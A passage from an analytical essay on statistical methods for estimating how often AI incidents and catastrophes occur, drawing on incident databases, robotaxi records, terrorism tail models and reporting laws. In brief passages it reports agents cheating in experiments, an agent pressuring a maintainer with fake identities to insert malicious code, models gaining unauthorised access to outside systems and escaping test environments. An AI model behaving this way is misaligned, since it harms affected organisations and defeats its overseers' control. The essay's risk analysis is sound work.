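The central forecast is for incidents to grow by about 44% a year, from 438 in 2026 to 1,902 in 2030. The 90% range for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500. If incidents instead grew by 30% a year from the forecast for 2025, there would be about 1,120 in 2030, which is below the range. The range seems too narrow for a forecast five years ahead, since it excludes such a modest slowdown.

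So far the database is growing faster than forecast. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new incident numbers from May to July 2026, compared with 101 from August to October 2025 in Atherton (2025). By mid-November 2026 the highest number was 1828, about 575 more than at the end of October 2025, whereas the forecast for 2026 was 438. The comparison is rough because the numbers reflect when editors added incidents, some of which happened in earlier years. The forecasters say that they are predicting database entries.

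### Incidents per use

One way to handle a changing rate is to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. If each use is as dangerous as before, the rate per use stays constant even when the yearly count rises steeply, and the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule applies again.

The reply is partly right. In the example of two events a year with yearly doubling, suppose that all the growth comes from use and that the analyst has accurate usage figures. The variance of the log of today's rate then falls from $2/N$ to $1/N$. A forecast for next year also has a variance of $1/N$, plus any uncertainty about future use. Leaving that uncertainty aside, reaching a 25% error one year ahead takes 16 events instead of 62. But the whole past still contains only 2.9 events, so even with usage figures the margin of error is a factor of about three.

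Choosing what to divide the number of incidents by is also difficult. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share isn't a measure of danger, because it would also fall if the press wrote more about AI investments.

To set prices, insurers need a better denominator for incident rates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) constructs an index of incidents involving the most advanced AI and divides it by an index of usage. The paper tests this ratio by leaving out one or two of its components at a time. This is a sensible check on whether a single source drives the result, but it can't detect a bias that the sources share, such as growing press interest.

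Trout and colleagues also report that business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If incidents doubled in the same year, incidents per dollar fell by more than half. But if the number of companies using AI rose by only 50%, incidents per company rose by a third. Whether AI seems to be getting safer or more dangerous can therefore depend on the denominator.

The danger of each use can change quickly too. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the harmful share of sensitive chatbot conversations nearly halved in a year. The unit used to measure AI use is also changing. A mile driven in 2026 is much like a mile driven in 2020, but an hour of AI use might once have meant a few questions to a chatbot and now means an agent rewriting a company's software. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months.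 They conclude that actuarial models will always lag behind the technology and that an insurer's old loss data will quickly lose its value.

Usage figures are still worth collecting. They may be all an analyst needs for common failures of a stable product. For serious incidents, they remove one source of error, but the shortage of events remains.

### New models

The danger per use can change suddenly when a new model is introduced, because models can behave very differently in the same situation. In Vaid's experiments, when the shared record contained a cheat that had been accepted, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents and none of the Claude Opus 5.5 agents.

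If a company replaces a model with one that causes a tenth as many incidents per hour of use, an analyst who relies on the old model's record will overestimate the new rate tenfold. The analyst will underestimate it tenfold if the new model instead causes ten times as many incidents per hour.

An analyst can pool the records of successive models instead of starting again with each one, but this helps much more if the models have similar rates. By the rule for prior knowledge, knowing the rates of similar systems is worth as much as observing $1/c^2$ events, where $c$ is the standard deviation of those rates divided by their mean. If rates typically differ by 25% from one model to the next, old models are worth up to 16 events. The three cheating rates in Vaid's experiments have a $c$ of about 0.9, which would make old models worth only about one event. Three models are too few to measure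 $c$ well, and other kinds of failure may have steadier rates. Pooling probably works better for harms that depend mainly on people, such as fraud with cloned voices, than for misbehaviour that a developer can train away.

Testing each new model is a more promising substitute for a long record. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use test scores to set prices, much as they would use data on past losses. If a model failed in 3% of scenarios, a test of 1,000 scenarios would produce about 30 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within 18%, and a developer could repeat the test before every release. But this works only for failures common enough to appear in the test. A failure that happened once in a million scenarios would almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000.

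## Estimating catastrophes when the record contains none

Every estimate so far has used at least a few recorded events, but there may be none for the worst AI incidents. Suppose a catastrophe is an AI incident that kills at least 1,000 people, and a complete record contains none. The maximum-likelihood rate $n/T$ and the standard error calculated from it are then both zero, which gives a useless range from zero to zero. A record with no catastrophes can still rule out high rates, but narrowing the estimate further requires evidence from smaller events, near misses or knowledge of how the systems work.

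### The rule of three

Under a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$, the chance of no events in exposure $T$ is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.996}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten clean years show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3 per year. (The exact intervals used earlier leave 2.5% at each end, which would give 3.7 instead of 3. With no events the lower end is already zero, so the whole 5% can go to the upper end.)

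Showing that the rate is below 1% a year takes 300 years without an event. A fairly safe system, with a true rate of 0.5% a year, would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of going that long without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 74%. If one event did occur, the upper limit on the rate would rise to $4.7/T$, and the analyst would need about 470 years instead of 300.

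AI has no such record, and its use has grown quickly. If exposure doubles every year and each use stays equally dangerous, all past use equals only 1.44 years of use at today's level. A record with no catastrophes then gives an upper limit of 3/1.44, or about 2.1 catastrophes a year. Hardly anyone thinks the rate is that high, but they need reasons other than the lack of past catastrophes to think so.

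Waiting doesn't lower this limit while use keeps doubling. Each year without a catastrophe halves the limit per hour of use, but people then use the systems for twice as many hours, so the limit per year stays at 2.1.

### Failure-free testing

Engineers ran into this problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where a single failure could kill hundreds of people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a long run without failures should give. If an analyst starts with a uniform prior, then after $T$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $s$ hours without one is

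$$\frac{T}{T+s}.$$

If $s$ equals $T$, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another. The Jeffreys prior raises the chance to 71%. An analyst needs strong evidence from outside the test to expect a failure-free run much longer than the test itself.

When AI exposure doubles every year, the coming year contains as much exposure as the whole past. The same calculation would then give a 50% chance of a catastrophe next year with the uniform prior and 29% with the Jeffreys prior. Neither figure is a sensible forecast, because the record contains so little information that both come almost entirely from the priors.

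Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability such software requires. A common target for critical aircraft systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 342,000 years of testing without a failure on a single machine, or 34 years on ten thousand machines running at once.

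Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and combining their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, engineers could test each one for a modest time and multiply the failure probabilities. But programmers may make the same mistakes in the difficult parts. Showing that the versions almost never fail together takes about as much testing as showing that one program almost never fails.

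AI systems can accumulate hours of use much faster than aircraft software. If people used a chatbot for a billion hours a month, three months without a catastrophe would be enough to show that it causes less than one per billion hours. But at that level of use, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly one catastrophe a month.

### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are probably the best case for this method. Their operators know how far they drive, and US regulators require crash reports, so exposure is measured and incidents are detected far better than for most AI systems.

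In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support a claim about their safety. Human drivers in the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate.

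Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. Those figures imply about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. With three crashes, the exact 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, compared with a rate of 0.21 for human drivers. Three crashes are enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower because the difference is so large.

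The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so any number of the three could have been fatal, from none to all. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo had none, the upper limit would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national average. That average includes freeways and rural roads, so the comparison with city taxis is rough. Cars with so few serious crashes probably also cause fewer deaths, but that conclusion relies on the link between injuries and deaths rather than on a count of deaths.

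A much shorter record is enough to estimate the rate of common crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's crash rate to within about 12%.

A record of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when more crashes were expected. Waymo had no serious or fatal crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the chance of this would be about one in 20,000. Waymo also had none in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 there, so the chance of no crashes would be 15% even if the cars were no safer. In an earlier update, Waymo put the expected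 number in Atlanta at roughly 1.2, which made that chance 30%.

Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take less than 16 months to match all the miles it has driven so far, and about 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

Smaller events are more common than catastrophes, and their sizes may follow a pattern that extends to larger ones. For many kinds of harm the pattern is roughly a power law. Above some threshold $x_{\min}$, the share of events larger than $x$ is then

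$$\Pr(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha-1)}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If $\alpha$ is 2.4, events ten times as large are 25 times as rare, at every scale.

For $n$ events with sizes $x_i$ above the threshold, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(\alpha) = n\ln(\alpha-1) - \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_{\min}}.$$

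Its slope is zero at $\hat\alpha = 1 + n/\sum\ln(x_i/x_{\min})$. Its curvature gives a Fisher information of $n/(\alpha-1)^2$, and so a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\alpha) = \frac{\alpha-1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The error is $1/\sqrt{n}$ as a fraction of $\alpha-1$, because the logarithms of the sizes are exponentially distributed, like the gaps between events in a Poisson process.

With 100 events and an exponent of 2.4, the standard error is only 0.14. But extrapolation magnifies it. The rate of events at least $R$ times the threshold is $\lambda R^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so an error in $\alpha$ changes the logarithm of that rate by $\ln R$ times as much. Adding the error in $\lambda$ gives the logarithm a variance of

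$$\frac{1 + \left[(\alpha-1)\ln R\right]^2}{n}.$$

For events 1,000 times the threshold, the numerator is about 95. The analyst therefore needs 95 times as many events for the same precision, or about 1,500 instead of 16 for a 25% error. The table gives the margin of error for an exponent of 2.4, as the factor by which the true rate could plausibly be higher or lower than the estimate. (The largest factors are rough.)

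| Events above the threshold | At the threshold | 10 times the threshold | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.9 | 8 | 57 | 410 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Suppose a record contains 30 AI incidents that each killed at least one person, and that a power law fitted to the death tolls has an exponent of 2.4. The best estimate is that one deadly incident in 16,000 would kill 1,000 people or more. The true figure could be from about one in 500 to one in 500,000, and this range assumes that the power law holds for even the largest incidents.

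### Attacks as large as 9/11

In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) applied the method to terrorism, which has a much longer record than AI. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They estimated the probability of at least one attack in that period as large as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their figures.

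They removed that attack from the data, which left a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people as the largest. Then they drew a new set of attacks at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, fitted a model to those that killed at least ten people, and used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack of the required size. They repeated this 10,000 times to get an average and a range. They tried three shapes for the tail, and for the power law they also tried a threshold set by computer.

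| Tail model | Chance of at least one attack that large, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power law, threshold of 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, threshold chosen by computer | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

The formula for extrapolation error reproduces the first range almost exactly. Roughly 1,100 of the attacks, or about 8%, killed at least ten people, so $\alpha$ has a standard error of about 0.04. Projecting that error to attacks 275 times the ten-death threshold gives a 90% range of 21% to 41%.

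The choice of model adds error that this formula leaves out. All four versions support Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion, that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. But the highest estimate of the chance that a single attack would be this large is nearly four times the lowest. About 1,100 attacks in the tail were not enough to determine which model was right. The 2,749 deaths were only five or six times the number in the next largest attack. The models would disagree more about even larger attacks, because the log-normal and stretched exponential eventually fall faster than any power law.

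The 11% to 35% range also leaves out one of their own results. When they fitted attacks separately by weapon type and combined the results, the estimate rose to 56%, with a range of 34% to 84%.

Forecasts also depend on how many ordinary attacks will occur. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard forecast a 4% to 12% chance of another attack as large as 9/11 if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19% to 46% if there were 2,000, and 64% to 94% if there were 10,000. No attack that large occurred in those years, but this is a weak test of the middle forecast, which gave a 54% to 81% chance of no such attack.

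### Severity ratings for AI incidents

Fitting a tail to AI incidents would require the size of each one, such as deaths or money lost. The MIT AI Incident Tracker comes closest to providing this. It rates AIID incidents for several types of harm, on a scale that the MIT AI Risk Repository describes as running from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on 10 June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. If the ratings are right, a rate estimated from ten events has a relative error of 32%.

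A language model assigned those ratings. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, considers the model's agreement with an expert consensus comparable to the agreement between two individual experts. But it acknowledges in *How is AI harming us?* that nobody has completed a systematic validation study. Even a small error rate could distort the count in the rarest category. If the model wrongly gave the top rating to one in 200 of the less severe incidents, about seven of the ten top ratings would be mistakes. People could easily check those ten, but they would also need to look for severe incidents that the model had rated too low.

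An analyst can't estimate an exponent from the ratings alone either. Giudici and colleagues treat them as a ranking, in which a 5 is worse than a 4 by an unknown amount, so a power law fitted to the numbers 1 to 5 would be meaningless. The analyst would first have to convert each rating into a range of deaths or dollars, and then use a method that accepts ranges instead of exact sizes.

The top rating also differs from a catastrophe as defined here. An incident can be catastrophic for its victims' finances without killing anyone, and a 2018 entry that lists an aircraft's passengers and crew as the harmed parties is rated only 4 for physical harm.

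### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, thanks to a safeguard or luck. Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so they seem useful when data on catastrophes is scarce. But many incident counts, including the one by Allmendinger and colleagues, leave them out.

Recent tests of AI agents produced several incidents, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The worst, in its view, happened during cybersecurity testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed and refused the code.

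A count of near misses isn't enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes. Suppose a record contains 100 near misses and no catastrophes. By the rule of three, the chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe is below about 3%. The upper limit on the catastrophe rate is then the near-miss rate multiplied by that chance:

$$\frac{100}{T} \times \frac{3}{100} = \frac{3}{T}.$$

This is the same limit as before. The 100 cancels out, so recording more near misses wouldn't lower it.

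Analysts can use near misses to estimate the rate of catastrophes before one has happened, if they know which safeguard stopped each near miss. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past three safeguards to cause a catastrophe. Of 1,000 dangerous actions, 100 get past the first safeguard, 10 get past the second, and none get past the third. The first two safeguards therefore each fail about 10% of the time. If the third also fails about 10% of the time in separate tests, about one in 1,000 dangerous actions should end in catastrophe.

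But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If a condition that disables all three is present for one dangerous action in 100, the chance of a catastrophe rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 90. This is a concern for AI because IST found the same three conditions in all the incidents it reviewed: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a way to reach the internet.

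Estimating a rate from near misses also requires a sensible measure of exposure. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought the models could have reached the internet, and found three cases. It found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious.

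Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is 21 per million, about 2,500 times the rate of four in 481 million, which is 8 per billion. The smaller set is more relevant for estimating how often a model breaks in when it has the opportunity, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered none. The four cases also weren't independent. All came from one outside partner's evaluations, where a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without access.

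### Catastrophes with causes of their own

The main objection to using small incidents is that a catastrophe may not be a larger version of one. Write $\lambda$ for the rate of ordinary incidents, $q$ for the share of them that grow into catastrophes, and $\mu$ for the rate of catastrophes from causes that never produce small incidents. The total rate of catastrophes is

$$\lambda q + \mu.$$

Extrapolation and near misses estimate only $\lambda q$. Even a million ordinary incidents would provide no evidence about $\mu$. The analyst can only bound $\mu$ by applying the rule of three to the catastrophe-free record.

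Clauset and Woodard suggest that the processes behind the largest terrorist attacks may not differ fundamentally from those behind smaller ones, since one distribution fits both. That is reasonable for bombings, but they also note that chemical and biological attacks, which could be very large, have been rare at every size. A record made up mostly of bombings and shootings is therefore a poor basis for estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic.

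The same objection seems to apply to the AI record. Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents, of which 567 were in the domain of malicious actors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says this domain consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A scam can't grow into an AI system escaping its developers' control, however many victims or however much money it involves. Including scams in a fitted tail could also make the estimate too high, if there is a limit to how many people a fraud can kill.

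The recent agent incidents weaken the objection for one type of catastrophe, loss of control. Agents broke out of test environments and entered real systems without permission, both plausible early steps toward it. An analyst could reasonably extrapolate from these incidents, but there are only a handful and they share causes. It seems best to estimate each route to catastrophe separately and to admit that some routes have no small incidents to learn from.

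### Catastrophes that nobody would survive to record

For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, a record with no such events may be weaker evidence of a low rate than it looks. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people can observe only histories in which they survived, so their records will contain too few of the disasters that tend to kill all observers.

If half of 1,000 possible histories of a planet contain a disaster that kills everyone 90% of the time, people survive in 50 of those 500 histories and in all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 groups of survivors, or 9%, would find such a disaster in their past, although its true probability was 50%. If the disaster always killed everyone, no survivors would ever find one. Their record would be clean whatever the rate, so the rule of three could not be used to bound it.

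Critics reply that being alive is itself evidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the record has a bias of this kind. Suppose two theories describe a disaster that always kills everyone, and one gives it a 50% chance of having happened by now while the other gives it 1%. The chance that people are alive with a clean record is 50% under the first theory and 99% under the second, so the observation favours the safer theory by about two to one. A clean record is equally likely under both theories only if the analyst assumes survival from the start. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to wonder whether the guns were loaded, even though the prisoner couldn't have observed their own death.

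Defenders of the original argument can answer that if many planets are inhabited, some observers will exist whichever theory is right, and they will all find themselves alive. The dispute therefore depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers haven't settled. The critics' position seems stronger for estimating how risky our own planet is, since a dangerous planet is less likely to have people on it now.

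For AI, the answer makes little practical difference. Plenty of people would survive to record an incident that killed 1,000. For human extinction, a record without catastrophes is too short to be strong evidence, whichever side is right.

### Whether a clean record carries over to stronger systems

A clean record is most useful when the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Waymo's injury crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, while the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. The record from Phoenix can therefore reasonably be used to help judge the cars in Atlanta. But none of the five cities gets appreciable snow, so the record is of little use for predicting how the cars would handle a blizzard.

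AI models change much more than that from one generation to the next. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

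If they are right, the absence of catastrophes is poor evidence about stronger models. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic once in a million uses and succeeds in one attempt in a million. Ten billion uses would cause 0.01 catastrophes on average, so the record would almost certainly contain none. If a more capable successor made attempts at the same rate but succeeded in one in a hundred, the same number of uses would cause 100 catastrophes on average.

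The first model would also have made about 10,000 failed attempts. A record of them would be much better evidence about its successor than the lack of catastrophes, if the successor had similar inclinations and didn't hide its attempts.

A clean record with earlier models can fail to carry over to later ones. In one small example, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment before attacking Hugging Face. According to IST, OpenAI acknowledged that the weakness the agents used wasn't new, and that earlier models had run into the same obstacle and given up. Those earlier attempts would have made the environment look secure.

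Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with the company's earlier models as part of its case that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. Both points are fair, but the possibility of sudden change makes experience with earlier models weaker evidence about the current ones.

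Limited capabilities may also offer less protection than they once did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more non-public data than the October review, covers the danger from AI systems that automate AI research. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

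An analyst can allow for such changes by discounting the old record, just as they would discount data from a related technology. If experience with earlier models counts for a tenth as much as experience with the newest one, the 1.44 years count as only 0.14, and the upper limit rises from 2.1 to 21 catastrophes a year.

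## Adding up the errors for an AI incident record, and what would reduce them

An estimate of how often AI will cause a catastrophe can be wrong because the record contains few serious incidents, misses others, and includes no catastrophes. If the errors from these three sources are independent, their variances add on a logarithmic scale, so an analyst can calculate the total and how much each source contributes. With a few dozen incidents, the largest error probably comes from extrapolating to events far worse than any on record.

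### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A database contains 40 AI incidents that each killed at least one person, and an analyst wants to estimate the rate of catastrophes, meaning incidents that kill at least 1,000. The incidents cluster, with a dispersion index $D$ of 4. Their rate has been growing, and the analyst must estimate the growth from the same 40 incidents. The database probably catches about 30% of deadly incidents, and the analyst is 95% sure of that figure to within a factor of three. Death tolls follow a power law with an exponent $\alpha$ of 2, so incidents that kill at least 1,000 people are 1,000 times as rare as incidents that kill at least one.

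If the rate seems to be doubling every year, 40 incidents imply about 28 recorded incidents a year at present. Dividing by 0.3 gives about 92 actual incidents a year, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.09 catastrophes a year, or one every 11 years. The logarithm of that estimate has a variance of

$$\frac{2D}{n} + \left(\frac{\ln 3}{1.96}\right)^2 + \frac{[(\alpha-1)\ln 1000]^2}{n} \approx 0.20 + 0.31 + 1.19 \approx 1.7.$$

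The first term is the counting error, doubled because the growth rate is unknown. The second comes from the detection probability and the third from the extrapolation. The standard deviation is 1.31, so the true rate could plausibly be 13 times higher or lower than the estimate, from one catastrophe in 140 years to 1.2 a year.

| Source of error | 40 incidents | 400 incidents | 400 incidents, detection probability known exactly |
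|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting, with clustering and unknown growth | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Detection probability | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Extrapolation to 1,000 deaths | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total variance | 1.71 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Margin of error (factor either way) | 13 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

The extrapolation accounts for 70% of the variance with 40 incidents, but with 400 incidents the detection probability accounts for that share. The result also depends on the exponent. If it were 2.4 instead of 2, the margin of error with 40 incidents would be a factor of 27.

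The lack of any catastrophe so far does little to narrow the range. If the rate had doubled every year to reach 1.2 a year now, the top of the range, we would expect only 1.7 catastrophes so far, and there would be an 18% chance of none.

### What the total leaves out

The largest source of error left out is probably the choice of tail model. Clauset and Woodard's estimates for terrorist attacks differed by a factor of nearly four between tail models, even with far more data. With only 40 incidents and a longer extrapolation, assuming an extra error of a factor of four either way seems modest. That would add 0.50 to the variance, raising the margin for 40 incidents from a factor of 13 to 18 and the best case in the table from 2.1 to 4.8.

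Some mistakes are too large for any margin of this kind to cover. For example, if something about these incidents prevents them from ever killing more than 500 people, the true rate of catastrophes from this source is zero.

The sum also assumes that the database records the same share of large incidents as small ones. Suppose instead that the chance of being recorded doubles each time the death toll rises tenfold. Going from one death to 1,000 takes three tenfold steps, so the estimated rate will be $2^3$, or eight, times too high, however many incidents are recorded.

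The estimate of 0.09 a year also leaves out new kinds of failure, because it covers only catastrophes that are larger versions of recorded incidents. For other catastrophes, the only upper limit on the rate comes from the record having no catastrophes so far. That limit is about 2.1 a year if use doubles annually, more than 20 times the estimate.

### Which data would help most

The next table shows how much each kind of data would reduce the margin of error by itself.

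| Improvement | Margin from 40 incidents | Margin from 400 incidents |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 13 | 3.7 |
| Severity grades for incidents a tenth as harmful | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Near misses logged at each safeguard | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Twice as many incidents | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Detection probability known exactly | 10 | 2.1 |
| Accurate usage figures | 12 | 3.7 |

For a small record, severity grading helps most. If the database also graded incidents a tenth as harmful, such as serious injuries, on a scale where ten injuries equal one death, the same power law would give 400 graded incidents instead of 40. The analyst would have to extrapolate further, to events 10,000 times the new threshold, but the larger count would more than make up for it. Grading also takes little work, since the incidents have already happened. Agarwal and Nene examined the AIID and AIAAIC in 2024 and found too little information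 in either to judge severity properly, and only six data fields in common.

Near misses can be used instead of the power law to estimate how often a deadly incident becomes a catastrophe. With three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, the answer would again be one in 1,000. A log of 100 attempts against each safeguard would contain about ten failures of each. The three estimated failure rates would then contribute a variance of about 0.27, compared with 1.19 for the extrapolation. (The figure for 400 incidents assumes 1,000 attempts against each safeguard.) This method assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which is doubtful, while the extrapolation assumes that the power law holds far beyond the data. If the two methods agreed, an analyst would have more reason to trust the answer.

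Waiting for more incidents reduces every error except the one in the detection probability, but people get hurt in the meantime. At a constant rate, going from 40 incidents to 400 would take nine times as long as the record has lasted. If the rate doubled every year, it would take a little over three years. In that time the database would gain 360 deadly incidents, and perhaps 840 more would be missing from it.

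More complete reporting reduces the error only if someone also measures how complete it is. Otherwise, people could mistake the higher count for a growing danger. Once the record has a few hundred incidents, measuring the detection probability becomes the most worthwhile option in the table.

Usage figures come last in the table only because it covers today's rate. With 40 incidents, the unknown growth rate raises the margin of error on a five-year forecast to a factor of about 40. Usage figures would bring that back down to a factor of 12 if all the growth came from use and the analyst could predict future use. They would also show whether the count was rising because systems had become more dangerous or only because there were more of them.

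### What reporting laws require

Governments have begun to require incident reports, but the rules cover few incidents and the public will see little of what companies submit.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Providers | No duty to publish reports |
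| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law in force by late July 2026 delayed the act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws moved to 2 August 2028. The delay applies to the first three sections of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report serious incidents is in a later chapter, but it concerns high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the delayed sections apply.

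The dates for the rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, didn't change. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* says the rules have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones, have to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the act go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. They also say the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

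California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts the reports from the state's public records law. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to ask how many people were harmed or how much people used the model.

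The threshold is also high. A California Assembly analysis describes a catastrophic risk under the bill as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mengesha and colleagues say that the California and New York laws cover only security breaches, loss of control and harm on that scale. Most of the 40 deadly incidents in the example would probably not qualify, so a database of these reports would contain few of the smaller events needed for extrapolation.

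New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same four items as California's law and also keeps the reports out of public records. The state opened its registration portal for large developers in November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Developers must register names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not usage (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

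That could change without a new law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) shows that the state office in charge may consider further reporting or publication requirements. Monthly hours of use and a count of people harmed would be obvious additions.

In mid-September 2026, the United States still had no general federal requirement to report AI incidents. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill that would require incident reporting and audits. It had passed committee but had not reached the House floor. Some sectors do have federal reporting rules, such as those for self-driving car crashes.

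An annual summary could support a rough estimate of the average rate, but if it gives only a total, nobody outside the office can check for clustering or see growth within the year. Officials will have more data. Both states also let the public report incidents, so an office could compare those reports with the developers' and estimate how many incidents both miss. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would put the data in one place, but comparing two states' lists would reveal little about unreported incidents, since the same companies would file in both.

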